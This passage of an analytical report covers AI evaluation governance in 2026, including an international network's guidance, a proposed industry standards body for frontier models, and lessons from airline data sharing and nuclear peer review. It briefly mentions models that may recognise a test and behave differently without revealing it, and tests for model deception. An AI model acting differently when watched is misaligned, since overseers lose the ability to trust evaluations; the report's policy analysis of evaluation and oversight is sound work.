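Scientific uncertainty explains much of why the Network has settled some questions and left others open. Members had run two exercises on AI graders before advising evaluators to check such graders against human judgements. They had run only one exercise on agents, with few models and unreliable test environments, and UK AISI described the field as still developing. The guidance also notes that a model may recognise a test and behave differently without revealing it. Researchers do not yet know how to measure this, according to the guidance, and no voting rule would settle the question.

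Uncertainty explains the other open questions less well. Experiments can show how much a published jailbreak helps an attacker, but governments may still disagree about how much risk to accept in return for openness. How flexible a report template should be is also partly a matter of preference, because a stricter template makes reports easier to compare but suits fewer kinds of test. A body that needs everyone's agreement would tend to adopt a general principle on such questions and leave out the detail.

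There is little direct evidence that this happened. UK AISI reported that "attendees" failed to reach consensus on only one question, how flexible templates should be, and the attendees included people from industry. They may have disagreed because evaluations vary so much, the reason UK AISI gave, and it is not clear that any member government objected.

Members' priorities may have mattered as much as either explanation. NIST said CAISI takes part in the Network to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and that it would keep advocating for US interests. The UK has emphasised trust and the adoption of AI. Guidance on routine capability tests serves all these aims, and the American draft gave members a text to start from. A guide to red-teaming would probably have raised harder questions about what to disclose.

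The Network has not published earlier drafts or a record of objections, either of which would help to distinguish between these causes. It has also not explained what it means by consensus, so it is unclear whether one member can keep a practice off the list, or whether the coordinator can declare agreement despite an objection, as chairs of Internet standards groups can under "rough consensus".

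## The 2026 plan for an industry standards body

AI companies also had trouble agreeing on common tests in 2026. In July, the head of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body backed by the US government. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia objected to new oversight, and the White House reportedly told the plan's supporters to get the industry to agree first. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body of their own.

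### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, published the original plan on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokerage firms under federal oversight. AI developers would provide most of the new body's funding, since it would need specialist staff and a great deal of computing power.

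The process would have four steps:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a passing score for each. Any model that reaches those scores counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer releases it openly.
2. The developer gives the body access up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception.
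4. The developer and the body deal with any critical flaws that appear after release.

Developers would help design the tests at first. Later, the body would write its own tests and keep them secret from developers, who could otherwise train their models to pass them.

Participation would be voluntary only at the start. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Developers would have a strong reason to join early, because those that stayed out might soon face compulsory tests that their competitors had helped to write.

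Events in June had made the idea more attractive. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis told Axios that independent members would hold a majority on the new body's board. He described the Trump administration's signals as very positive and said he hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year.

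The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed with the direction but had called for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. TechCentral also noted that Hassabis had not explained how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

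### The White House's reported condition

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) is a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. According to the summary, the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Stan (2026), drawing on the same report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both could be true, since the executives' opposition may have reduced officials' support for the draft. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also relayed a report that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea.

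Citing unnamed sources, 李 reports that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a consensus on standards within the industry before the government went any further. It is unclear whose agreement would count. If the administration meant only the three companies, they had nearly met the condition already. If it meant the whole industry, Meta could hold up a government-backed body by continuing to object. Nvidia might be able to do the same, although it is best known for selling chips to AI developers.

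Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could try to win over the objectors or go ahead without them. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three had begun discussing a joint body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for slower development. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis's proposal.

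### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 24 September, The Information reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch their body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 lists four planned functions:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
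- specifying what developers must do to keep the voluntary commitments they have already made
- certifying independent auditors.

The third of these could make existing promises easier to check. Wang and colleagues had to devise their own indicators to score the White House commitments. A standards body could, for example, define in advance what counts as sharing information about a risk.

In arrangements such as OpenAI's programme, the developer chooses its own evaluators. Certification would address this weakness by limiting the choice to auditors that the authority had approved. How much this helps depends on how independent the authority is from the three companies that set it up.

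The working group had not decided whether the authority would also test models itself. CAISI, the US government's institute, already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. They wanted to add to CAISI's testing but had not settled how to divide the work. Standards can be written with little confidential information, but testing unreleased models requires access to several competitors' most valuable products. OpenAI and Anthropic struggled to agree on terms even for testing each other's commercial models.

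Membership was also undecided. According to 李, the companies did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be part of the first round of evaluations, but the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The authority itself would set the benchmarks for judging whether they had.

Stan noted that the reports did not set out any enforcement powers. The reports also do not describe a voting rule, so it is unclear whether one of the three founders could block a standard that its own model would fail.

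The search for leaders was further along. The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, about becoming chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). They had also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The founders may have wanted someone acceptable to both parties. 李 names METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. If Barnes took the post, someone else would need to decide whether the authority should certify METR.

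### Three other groupings

Companies joined or proposed other arrangements during the same months. They differ mainly in how much freedom they leave each participant.

| Arrangement | Who took part | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, August | An alliance that includes Nvidia proposed it | Sharing information about incidents |
| White House accord, September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee |
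| Paris call, November | Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | Support for independent evaluations and better incident reporting |

The accord is the most striking of the three because Meta and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, five days after The Information reported the three companies' plan. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, during training and deployment, and to let an outsider assess whether the monitoring works. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. But The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document creates no legal duty or penalty, puts no agency in charge of compliance, and sets no detailed technical standards for the auditors.

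Each signatory can also choose its own auditor, and no government licence is needed. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as an advantage. The terms also fit Meta's view that each company should be responsible for its own products. The accord could therefore attract both supporters and opponents of a common standards body, but it did so by leaving out most of what they disagreed about.

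The Cato Institute suggests that the accord may still have some force, because the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks a public promise. It would be easier to enforce a specific promise, such as hiring an auditor by a certain date, than a general one, such as having robust controls.

SAFE and the Paris call help show what the companies objected to. Nvidia's participation in SAFE suggests it is willing to cooperate on incidents even though Huang opposes new regulation. Meta, similarly, is a party to the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary information-sharing agreement.

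Google and Meta had not signed the Paris call when the press reported it. Google's absence is weak evidence about its views on independent evaluation, since the company had signed the White House accord and was helping to plan a body that would support third-party tests. The companies may have differed over the wording, the timing or the French government's role. Only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have joined the standards plan, the accord and the Paris call.

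### Where the plan stood in December

In early December 2026 the authority was still a plan, with no confirmed launch. Its founders were aiming for early 2027. Hassabis had hoped it would be operating by the end of 2026, but that looked unlikely.

Officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company was to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it would introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies were to have minimum standards for those controls, and would "aim to" have their board committees review compliance.

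The three founders had meanwhile gone back to asking governments to act. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, quotes his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact.

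These proposals suggest that the authority's founders doubted it would be enough without a law. The companies had not necessarily abandoned the authority, since it could write the technical standards that a law refers to.

### What three companies can do without the rest

The best argument for going ahead is that the industry might never have reached consensus. Zuckerberg and Huang objected to common oversight in principle, so a better draft probably would not have changed their minds. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic build many of the most capable models, and a standard for those models alone would still address much of the risk. As in the example of the five developers, a project can be worthwhile with a few willing participants, even if the most reluctant one stays out.

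The authority could also give the government tests to adopt. Officials who could not agree on a draft order might find it easier to endorse tests that companies had already used for a year. Hassabis's July plan followed the same order, with voluntary tests first and legal force later.

There is only modest evidence so far that a smaller group moves faster. By December, the accord's six signatories had a text and deadlines, while the three companies had not settled their body's membership or functions. But the signatories had mostly promised things each could do alone, such as hiring an auditor. Writing a test that competitors' models must all pass is much harder, and nobody yet knows whether three companies can do it quickly.

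The benefits of a three-company standard may also shrink over time. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open models could have today's cyber abilities along with far more serious biological and nuclear ones. If he is right, a body without open-model developers would soon miss many of the models it was meant to test.

### The objections from outside

Meta's objection is the most general. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and his company argues that neither a public nor a private body should govern AI, according to ETV Bharat. Huang calls safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves, and fears that regulation would slow innovation. A company knows its own systems best, but its customers and neighbours bear much of the harm from its mistakes, and they cannot compare its safety claims with a competitor's unless both use the same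 tests.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accepts the need for guardrails but objects to the people writing them. He accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. 李 reports that some in the industry also worry that the authority could become a barrier to entry and leave open-model developers with little say in the standards. Smaller developers had already felt excluded after large AI companies met officials at the White House in early August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy.

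Cost is another concern. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's proposed legislation "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that startups can't. His argument was about the legislation rather than the standards body, but it applies to any audit that costs the same for companies of every size. A $2 million audit would cost a developer with $20 million in revenue 10% of that revenue, compared with 0.01% for a developer with $20 billion.

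Open-model developers would have another difficulty with Hassabis's fourth step. They can publish a corrected version of a model but cannot make people who downloaded the old one switch, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers can correct a flaw for every user at once. Companies with mostly closed models might easily overlook this when writing the rules.

A right to opt out does not fully resolve these objections. Cohere could ignore a voluntary standard, but customers might start to demand it, or Congress might copy it into law. By then, Cohere would have missed the chance to influence the text.

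### The founders' replies

Hassabis had anticipated some of this in July. His plan exempts models below the frontier, including those from startups and universities, and reserves board seats for representatives of open-source developers. Any organisation whose model meets the benchmarks could become a "Frontier Lab", and he expects companies to want the label for its prestige.

Amodei has acknowledged that his support for regulation attracts accusations of regulatory capture. He answers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic has tried to put prudence ahead of profit. Besides the antitrust waiver, he proposed in the same essay that governments help companies coordinate, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Such government involvement would give outsiders someone to complain to besides the founders.

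The exemption for smaller models is a good reply to the argument about cost, but it does less to address Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. The places for open-source representatives would help with that complaint, though Hassabis proposed them as part of a body under federal oversight. Reports on the three companies' plan do not establish whether it still includes those places or the independent majority on the board.

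The exemption also depends on where the authority sets its benchmarks. If it fixes them at the level where a model can give serious help with a cyberattack, small developers will be exempt today but will have to pay for the tests once cheaper technology brings their models to that level. If the authority instead raises the benchmarks as the best models improve, small developers will stay exempt, and so will models dangerous enough to need testing. According to the Axios article, safety advocates already worry about small models that users can download and strip of their safeguards. Hassabis favours regular updates to the benchmarks but does not say which approach they should follow.

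## Incident data sharing among airlines

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to start their standards body without government oversight. US airlines, by contrast, work on safety with their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), through two linked bodies. In the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), founded in 1997, airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies choose safety measures. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which followed in 2007, pools airlines' flight data and staff reports to find dangers that a single airline would probably miss.

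A 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, shows why pooling incident data helps. The pilots of a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway. According to Rosenkrans's *Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)*, the FAA then searched 5.4 million records and found 116 earlier events of the same kind. An FAA official thought probably no single airline's records would have revealed more than one.

### Who approves a study, and who approves a remedy

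CAST grew out of two crashes in 1996 that killed 340 people. According to ASIAS, a White House commission told the FAA in February 1997 to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. CAST adopted the same 80% goal.

Slides from a 2017 presentation by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) list 16 members and four observers. Airlines belong mainly through trade associations, while Boeing and Airbus are members themselves. Unions represent pilots and air traffic controllers, and the FAA, NASA and the Department of Defense are also members. The slides describe CAST's method as "voluntary commitments" and "consensus decision-making". CAST's public presentations do not make clear whether a single union or manufacturer can block a measure by continuing to object.

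CAST has a practical reason to seek wide agreement. When it approves a measure, which it calls a safety enhancement, the members that must carry it out commit money and staff. *No Turning Back* (Rosenkrans, 2011) gives the examples of manufacturers improving their designs and airlines changing how they train crews. A majority could vote for a redesign over Boeing's objection, but only Boeing could do the work, and CAST has no power to force it to. An individual airline may also ignore a measure that its trade association accepted. In late 2011, the FAA was still consulting on a plan to collect data about which measures airlines had adopted.

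ASIAS has its own Executive Board, with representatives from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions. According to *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, the Board approves every analysis, assigns a team to it, and passes the findings to a body such as CAST, which decides whether to act. A member can therefore support a study without committing to pay for a remedy. That probably makes studies easier to approve, although the audit does not describe how the Board votes.

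### How the data lose their names

Airlines supply two main kinds of confidential data. Aircraft recorders log measurements such as speed and height on every flight, and employees write reports about hazards and their own mistakes. The reporting schemes let employees admit violations without fear of legal or disciplinary action.

Each airline does the first round of anonymising itself, removing details that identify its crew and company before it submits data to MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs a research centre for the FAA. This limits what a leak from MITRE would expose. MITRE then combines the airlines' data with radar tracks, weather records and other sources. Under the arrangements Rosenkrans described in 2008, the original data stayed with the airlines, and MITRE received only encrypted summaries.

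Anonymous data are harder to analyse. An analyst who doesn't know which flight a record came from can't look up the weather the pilots faced. NASA helped solve this with a system that attached airport weather to a flight's data while hiding the flight number, airline and pilots. In 2015, eight years after ASIAS began, members agreed to let analysts combine different sources flight by flight. The current description of ASIAS lists de-identification as part of its own intake process, so MITRE may now do more of the de-identification.

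An airline can compare its own figures with the combined figures for similar airlines, but it cannot see any competitor's data.

### What members may withhold, and what nobody may do

The FAA cannot require an airline to share these data. The 2013 audit found rare cases in which an airline collected reports from its mechanics, dispatchers or cabin crew but did not pass them to ASIAS. An airline can therefore withhold a whole category of data.

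It is less clear whether an airline may withhold its data from a single study it dislikes. Each airline signs a memorandum with MITRE that sets the conditions for using its data, but neither the audit nor Rosenkrans's articles mention a right to withdraw data from a study the Board has approved. Since the data come in under a standing agreement, an airline that does nothing presumably contributes to every study the Board approves.

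ASIAS members may use shared information only to improve safety, and nobody may use it to punish an airline or an employee. The FAA also does not give the confidential data to the inspectors who oversee individual airlines. Airlines, pilot unions and the FAA spent about ten years working out such legal protections before the FAA issued its guidance on flight data in 2004. ASIAS began three years later.

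### From a cluster of alarms to a safety measure

The programme's first commissioned study concerned terrain warning systems, which sound an alarm in the cockpit when an aircraft gets too close to the ground or approaches it too fast. Airlines' flight data showed clusters of unexplained alarms near several airports in mountainous areas. The FAA worried that pilots who heard too many of them would no longer react immediately.

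1. In December 2007, the Executive Board told its analysis team to go ahead with the study.
2. The team compared the locations of the alarms with radar tracks, terrain maps and the minimum altitudes to which controllers may direct aircraft. On one day, at least six flights approaching one airport descended below the minimum for the area, on the same paths that produced alarms.
3. The team looked for causes. Controllers had directed some crews to make sharp turns or descend steeply, and older versions of the warning software seemed to cope less well with rising ground.
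4. The team identified possible remedies, including new minimum altitudes, different arrival routes and better software. It finished the study in 2008.
5. CAST adopted its first safety enhancements based on the work in 2009. According to ASIAS, the analysis led to three in all.

The first measures came between one and two years after the Board's approval. FAA analysts later used the findings to look for the same problem elsewhere in the country.

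The airlines had little reason to object to this study because it examined places and equipment, and air traffic controllers and manufacturers were responsible for several of the remedies. No airline had to worry about ranking last, as a developer might in a shared evaluation of AI models.

### Requests that the programme refused or narrowed

The 2013 audit and Rosenkrans's articles name no study the Board rejected. The FAA's Jay Pardee said in 2011 that ASIAS's agreements with airlines had not kept it from completing any work it had begun. His statement does not cover any proposals the Board turned down, or ideas analysts never proposed because they expected a refusal.

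An FAA office that writes instructions for inspectors told the auditors it could not identify national safety trends without the airlines' confidential data, but ASIAS officials said they could not give it direct access. In the auditors' survey of inspectors and analysts, 74% of those who knew of ASIAS said that national trends would improve their oversight. The FAA had promised to provide these trends by 2010 but later moved the date to December 2015.

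The inspectors asked for trends across the whole industry, which need not reveal who reported what. But an inspector who learned that a certain aircraft type had a problem could inspect the airlines that fly it more closely, and some airlines might then regret supplying the data. The auditors recommended sharing trends in a protected form, which would give inspectors some of the benefit with less risk to the airlines.

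Accident investigators have more access, but it is closely controlled. Since November 2012, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has been able to request ASIAS information after a US airline has an accident in the United States. *Sharing the Wealth* (Rosenkrans, 2013) explains that the Executive Board must agree before investigators go beyond their original request or publish anything from ASIAS. The board would not let them compare the crew in an accident with the industry norm, but it would probably let them publish data from several airlines on how ice affects a fuel system. Both examples are hypothetical, and Rosenkrans reports no actual refusal.

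Investigators therefore need the Executive Board's consent to cite what they have learned in their report. If the Board refuses, they can still use the information to decide where else to look.

### Who joined, and how much they supplied

| Date | Airlines taking part | Share of US airline operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 7 or 11 | Not given |
| November 2011 | 40 | Not given |
| January 2013 | 44 | 95% |
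| September 2020 | 41 | 99% |

For 2007, ASIAS counts seven airlines that signed agreements, while the 2013 audit counts 11 original members that MITRE inherited. Mergers may explain why the number of airlines fell after 2013 even though their share of operations rose. The programme now has more than 220 members, including the 45 commercial airlines listed on its website and operators of helicopters and private aircraft.

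Much of ASIAS's early growth followed the crash of a Colgan Air flight in February 2009. That June, the FAA called on airlines to set up voluntary safety programmes. ASIAS membership at least doubled between August 2009 and late 2011, with airlines joining voluntarily but at their regulator's request.

In 2013, ASIAS members accounted for 95% of operations, but ASIAS had recorded flight data for only about 41%. Some airlines had no recording programme, some older aircraft lacked the equipment, and one airline captured only 60–75% of its data each month because it had too few mechanics to download it. MITRE could only ask airlines for improvements. These gaps look more like the result of cost than of reluctance, but a list of members would not show them in either case.

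Airlines could also free ride, because those that had not joined could still get most of the programme's results at twice-yearly meetings and through their trade associations. In the example of the five developers, publishing results made participants leave one by one, but airlines had reasons to stay that the example leaves out. The FAA paid for the programme, anonymity limited members' risk, and members could compare themselves with the rest of the industry. Paul Morell, then head of safety at US Airways, said he could use ASIAS to find out whether a problem at one airport affected only his airline.

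### The fall in fatal accidents

By 2007, CAST was reporting that it had beaten its 80% target. USAST's *CAST Safety Enhancements* states that the fatality rate in US commercial aviation had fallen by 83% and attributes the drop to CAST's measures. AeroSafety World (2007), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, reported a 73% decline in the risk of fatal accidents.

The gap may come from different years or different measures. CAST's targets refer to "fatality risk", whereas ASIAS applies the 83% to the rate of fatal accidents. An accident that kills one of 100 passengers counts the same in that rate as one that kills all 100, but the second adds 100 times as much to the average passenger's risk of dying. The ASIAS timeline doesn't give the baseline years or the method of calculation, so readers cannot check the figure from it.

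The choice of baseline could matter a good deal. The founders of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) were responding to an unusually bad year, 1996. If the baseline includes that year, some of the decline would probably have happened anyway as accidents returned to a more normal level. In its slides, CAST counts 128 accidents that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft between 1987 and 2011, or about five a year. With so few accidents, one or two more could noticeably change the result for a short period.

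Even an exact figure would not show that consensus made flying safer, because CAST decided by consensus throughout and there is no period of majority voting for comparison. Flying had also been getting safer for a long time. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) reports that US commercial aviation safety improved more than 40-fold over several decades. An 83% fall is roughly a sixfold improvement, so by this rough comparison much of the gain came outside CAST's first decade. During that decade, airlines also bought newer aircraft and the FAA kept making its own rules.

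ASIAS did not help CAST meet its first target, since it began in the same autumn that CAST announced it had met the target. The 2013 audit found that confidential ASIAS data had led to only five of CAST's 76 safety enhancements. Two years earlier, Rosenkrans had counted seven, perhaps using a broader definition. CAST already had about 70 measures by early 2008, so most of the measures must have come from studying past accidents. CAST first adopted measures based entirely on ASIAS information, without an earlier accident or incident to prompt them, in 2014.

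The evidence shows only that consensus did not stop competitors, unions and a regulator from agreeing on dozens of measures and continuing to work together while accidents became rarer. A different rule might have worked as well.

### The programme since 2020

The inspector general reviewed ASIAS again at the request of Congress. DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that the FAA still had no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis, and that inspectors still lacked access to national trends more than five years after the revised deadline. The FAA had once planned to finish its main work on predicting risks by 2018, but now expected to finish in 2025. The FAA accepted all three recommendations.

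In 2024, ASIAS and CAST became part of the US Aviation Safety Team (USAST), which also covers private flying and helicopters. An ASIAS working group now assesses each possible danger first. If the danger seems to affect the whole system, another team can enter it in a national register, and USAST decides what to do next. USAST says the resulting safety measures remain voluntary. The register should help set the priorities that the auditors found lacking. It also moves some decisions from the separate teams to a central body. USAST's public pages do not explain how that body settles disagreements.

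ASIAS began developing a modernised system in 2025. In January 2026, the FAA (2026) announced a new safety oversight office that will manage risk across the agency, which may change how the agency uses ASIAS findings.

### What AI developers have in common with airlines

AI developers have no participating regulator comparable to the FAA, which sits on both bodies, pays for ASIAS, and has agreed not to use the data for punishment. That promise is valuable because the FAA could otherwise penalise an airline for what it reported. The US institute, CAISI, does not license AI developers, so a similar promise from it would do little to reassure a developer worried about lawsuits or other agencies.

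The proposed antitrust exemption would protect AI companies when they share information, but airlines and their employees also have protection for what they admit. Without similar protection, a developer would still have a legal reason to keep quiet about a serious flaw in its model. The airlines' experience suggests that such protection can take years to negotiate and can keep regulators from getting information they want, as has happened to the FAA's inspectors.

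Many airlines also fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so one airline's alarm is direct evidence of a danger to others. AI developers each train their own models, and a flaw in one may not exist in another, although some jailbreaks work on several. Common equipment also helps hide who sent a report, because an alarm on a widely used aircraft could have come from any of dozens of airlines. The wording of an AI model's answer might reveal which of six companies built it.

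A disaster at one AI developer may hurt the others, much as a crash at one airline does. After the Colgan crash, Congress passed a safety law that applied to other airlines too, and a disaster involving one AI company could bring new rules for all of them. But a developer may gain customers when a rival's model fails in a smaller, embarrassing way. A consortium would need some other reason for members to be frank about those failures, such as the pressure nuclear operators face from insurers and peers.

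## Peer review among nuclear plant operators

An airline can keep a whole category of data out of ASIAS and remain a member. US nuclear operators have less freedom in practice. The law does not require them to join their industry's peer-review body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but a company that lost its membership could have trouble insuring its reactors.

The operators founded INPO in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, organises similar reviews worldwide. Neither body is a regulator. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and can order them to shut down.

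According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company that operates or builds commercial reactors in the United States has been a member of INPO since it began. The members elect INPO's board each year from their own senior executives. They also gave INPO the authority to pressure any one of them, because they recognised that one company's actions affect them all.

### How INPO evaluates a plant

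In 2007, INPO evaluated each plant about every two years:

1. INPO and the industry agree in advance on performance objectives, which often demand more than the law does. They cover areas such as operations, maintenance, engineering and training.
2. A team of 15 to 20 people visits the plant. It includes staff from other operators and from the plant's own company. They watch people at work and observe how control-room crews perform in a simulator.
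3. At an exit meeting, the team tells the company's chief executive what it found and gives the plant a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5. A 5 means that the margin of safety is substantially reduced. The team may add subjective comments about problems that have not yet affected performance.
4. The company commits to specific corrections, which INPO includes in its final report.
5. Later teams check whether the corrections worked.

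INPO has since made the process more flexible. In part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026), INPO explains that full WANO peer reviews now alternate with INPO visits, whose team size depends on how well the plant has performed. The smallest team has four people. INPO still gives a grade from 1 to 5 and reports to the chief executive at an exit meeting.

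These visits depend on staff from other operators. INPO has about 375 people of its own, including those on long-term loan, and expected the industry to lend it another 650 for short assignments in 2025. An operator that accepts a visit therefore lets employees of other companies, some of them competitors, see how its plant works.

### Who learns the grade

The grade began at INPO's 1983 workshop for chief executives, where INPO gave each executive a set of indicators for each plant, including an overall assessment. It is unclear from INPO's account whether the executives all saw one another's results. The board later decided that INPO should give each assessment privately at the exit meeting.

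INPO now treats individual plants' results as private, and members may not share its reports outside their own organisations. Neither its 2007 account nor its 2026 one describes INPO announcing every grade to the assembled chief executives. Some grades still become public. In May 2021, a union representative wrote in a public notice that the Nine Mile Point plant in New York was "an INPO 2 plant" with hopes of becoming a 1 (Bradshaw, 2021).

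If a company ignores INPO or keeps performing poorly, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board of directors. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It had never done this by 2007, but it expected a suspension to seriously affect a company's ability to keep operating, partly by limiting its access to insurance.

### What the insurer requires

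The insurer in question is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company whose policyholders are also its members. Clark (2015), in *Errata- Nuclear insurance Protection*, sent the NRC a copy of NEIL's 2014 property policy for the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors. It covered up to $1.5 billion for one accident and set out several ways in which the plant could lose that cover:

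- If INPO suspends or cancels the operator's membership, the policyholder has five business days to tell NEIL. If it does not, and NEIL does not hear from anyone else in that time, the policy ends automatically.
- NEIL may cancel the policy for any reason on 60 days' notice, with its board's approval.
- NEIL may raise the premium or the deductible, or suspend part of the cover, if the plant breaks a mandatory rule in NEIL's own safety standards.
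- NEIL may suspend cover immediately if the NRC orders a reactor to shut down or takes away its licence.

Losing INPO membership therefore did not by itself end the cover, as long as the operator reported it. But NEIL could then give notice, and the plant could be without this policy in about two months. The clause on safety standards tied premium increases to NEIL's rules rather than to INPO's grade. However, NEIL does receive INPO's evaluation reports and checks them for problems that could make a plant uninsurable.

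The policy also gave operators a financial reason to care about one another's plants. South Texas paid a premium of $4.785 million for the year, but NEIL could demand up to another $47.85 million, ten times the premium, if accidents at any members' plants cost it too much.

In the example of the five developers, E loses 2 by taking part in the project. If E could refuse only by leaving the consortium, and would lose more than 2 by leaving, it would take part. INPO's members are in a similar position, since refusing an evaluation could start the procedure that ends in suspension. But the threat of a larger loss guarantees only that a company will let the evaluators in, and the company may still ignore what they tell it, as the owner of one Pennsylvania plant did for several years.

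### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom. In January 1988 its president, Austin (1988), forwarded to the NRC a long private letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate. The letter is a rare public record of how INPO deals with a failing member.

| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds declining performance | |
| January 1986 | Gives the plant a 5, the lowest grade | |
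| June 1986 | | Imposes a $200,000 penalty for operators' errors |
| November 1986 | Raises the grade to 4 | Chairman meets the company's chief executive privately |
| March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | Returns the grade to 5 | Commissioners reject the company's explanation |
| January 1988 | Writes to the company's board | |
| August 1988 | | Proposes a $1.25 million fine |
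| April 1989 | | Allows the plant to restart |

INPO's evaluators told the company's leaders early on that plant managers did not enforce standards or hold people to account. The company responded with two improvement programmes and a change of management, and Austin maintained that it had dealt with its problems "aggressively". But Pate found the executives so defensive at the exit meeting in January 1986 that he sent the chief executive a special letter about it. In April he met privately with the chief executive and Austin.

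On 24 March 1987, the NRC received information that operators had been sleeping in the control room. According to Pate, the information came from engineers whom the company had hired from General Electric to make the operators more professional, and who had first tried to tell the company's managers. A week later the NRC ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) blames both plant and corporate managers for failing to identify and correct the problem.

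At the chief executive's request, INPO then formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery. The company sent the NRC a recovery plan in August without properly showing it to the panel first. The panel twice told senior managers that they were not accepting the head office's share of the blame. In September the company told the NRC's commissioners that the problems were mainly the plant's own. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) quoted a spokesman who called the chairman's response "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give".

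INPO's access was also limited. In December, Austin refused to let INPO and the panel see the company's interviews about the sleeping operators. After Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, Austin allowed one INPO manager to read the interviews at the company's headquarters. They included reports that everyone in the control room had once been asleep and that operators had played video games on duty.

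Pate wrote to the chairman of the board's special committee on 11 January 1988. He called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and argued that reorganising the same managers would not fix it. He also asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin sent the NRC its copy on 29 January, with a note saying that the letter raised no new substantive issues. He resigned on 3 February, after the criticism became public, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

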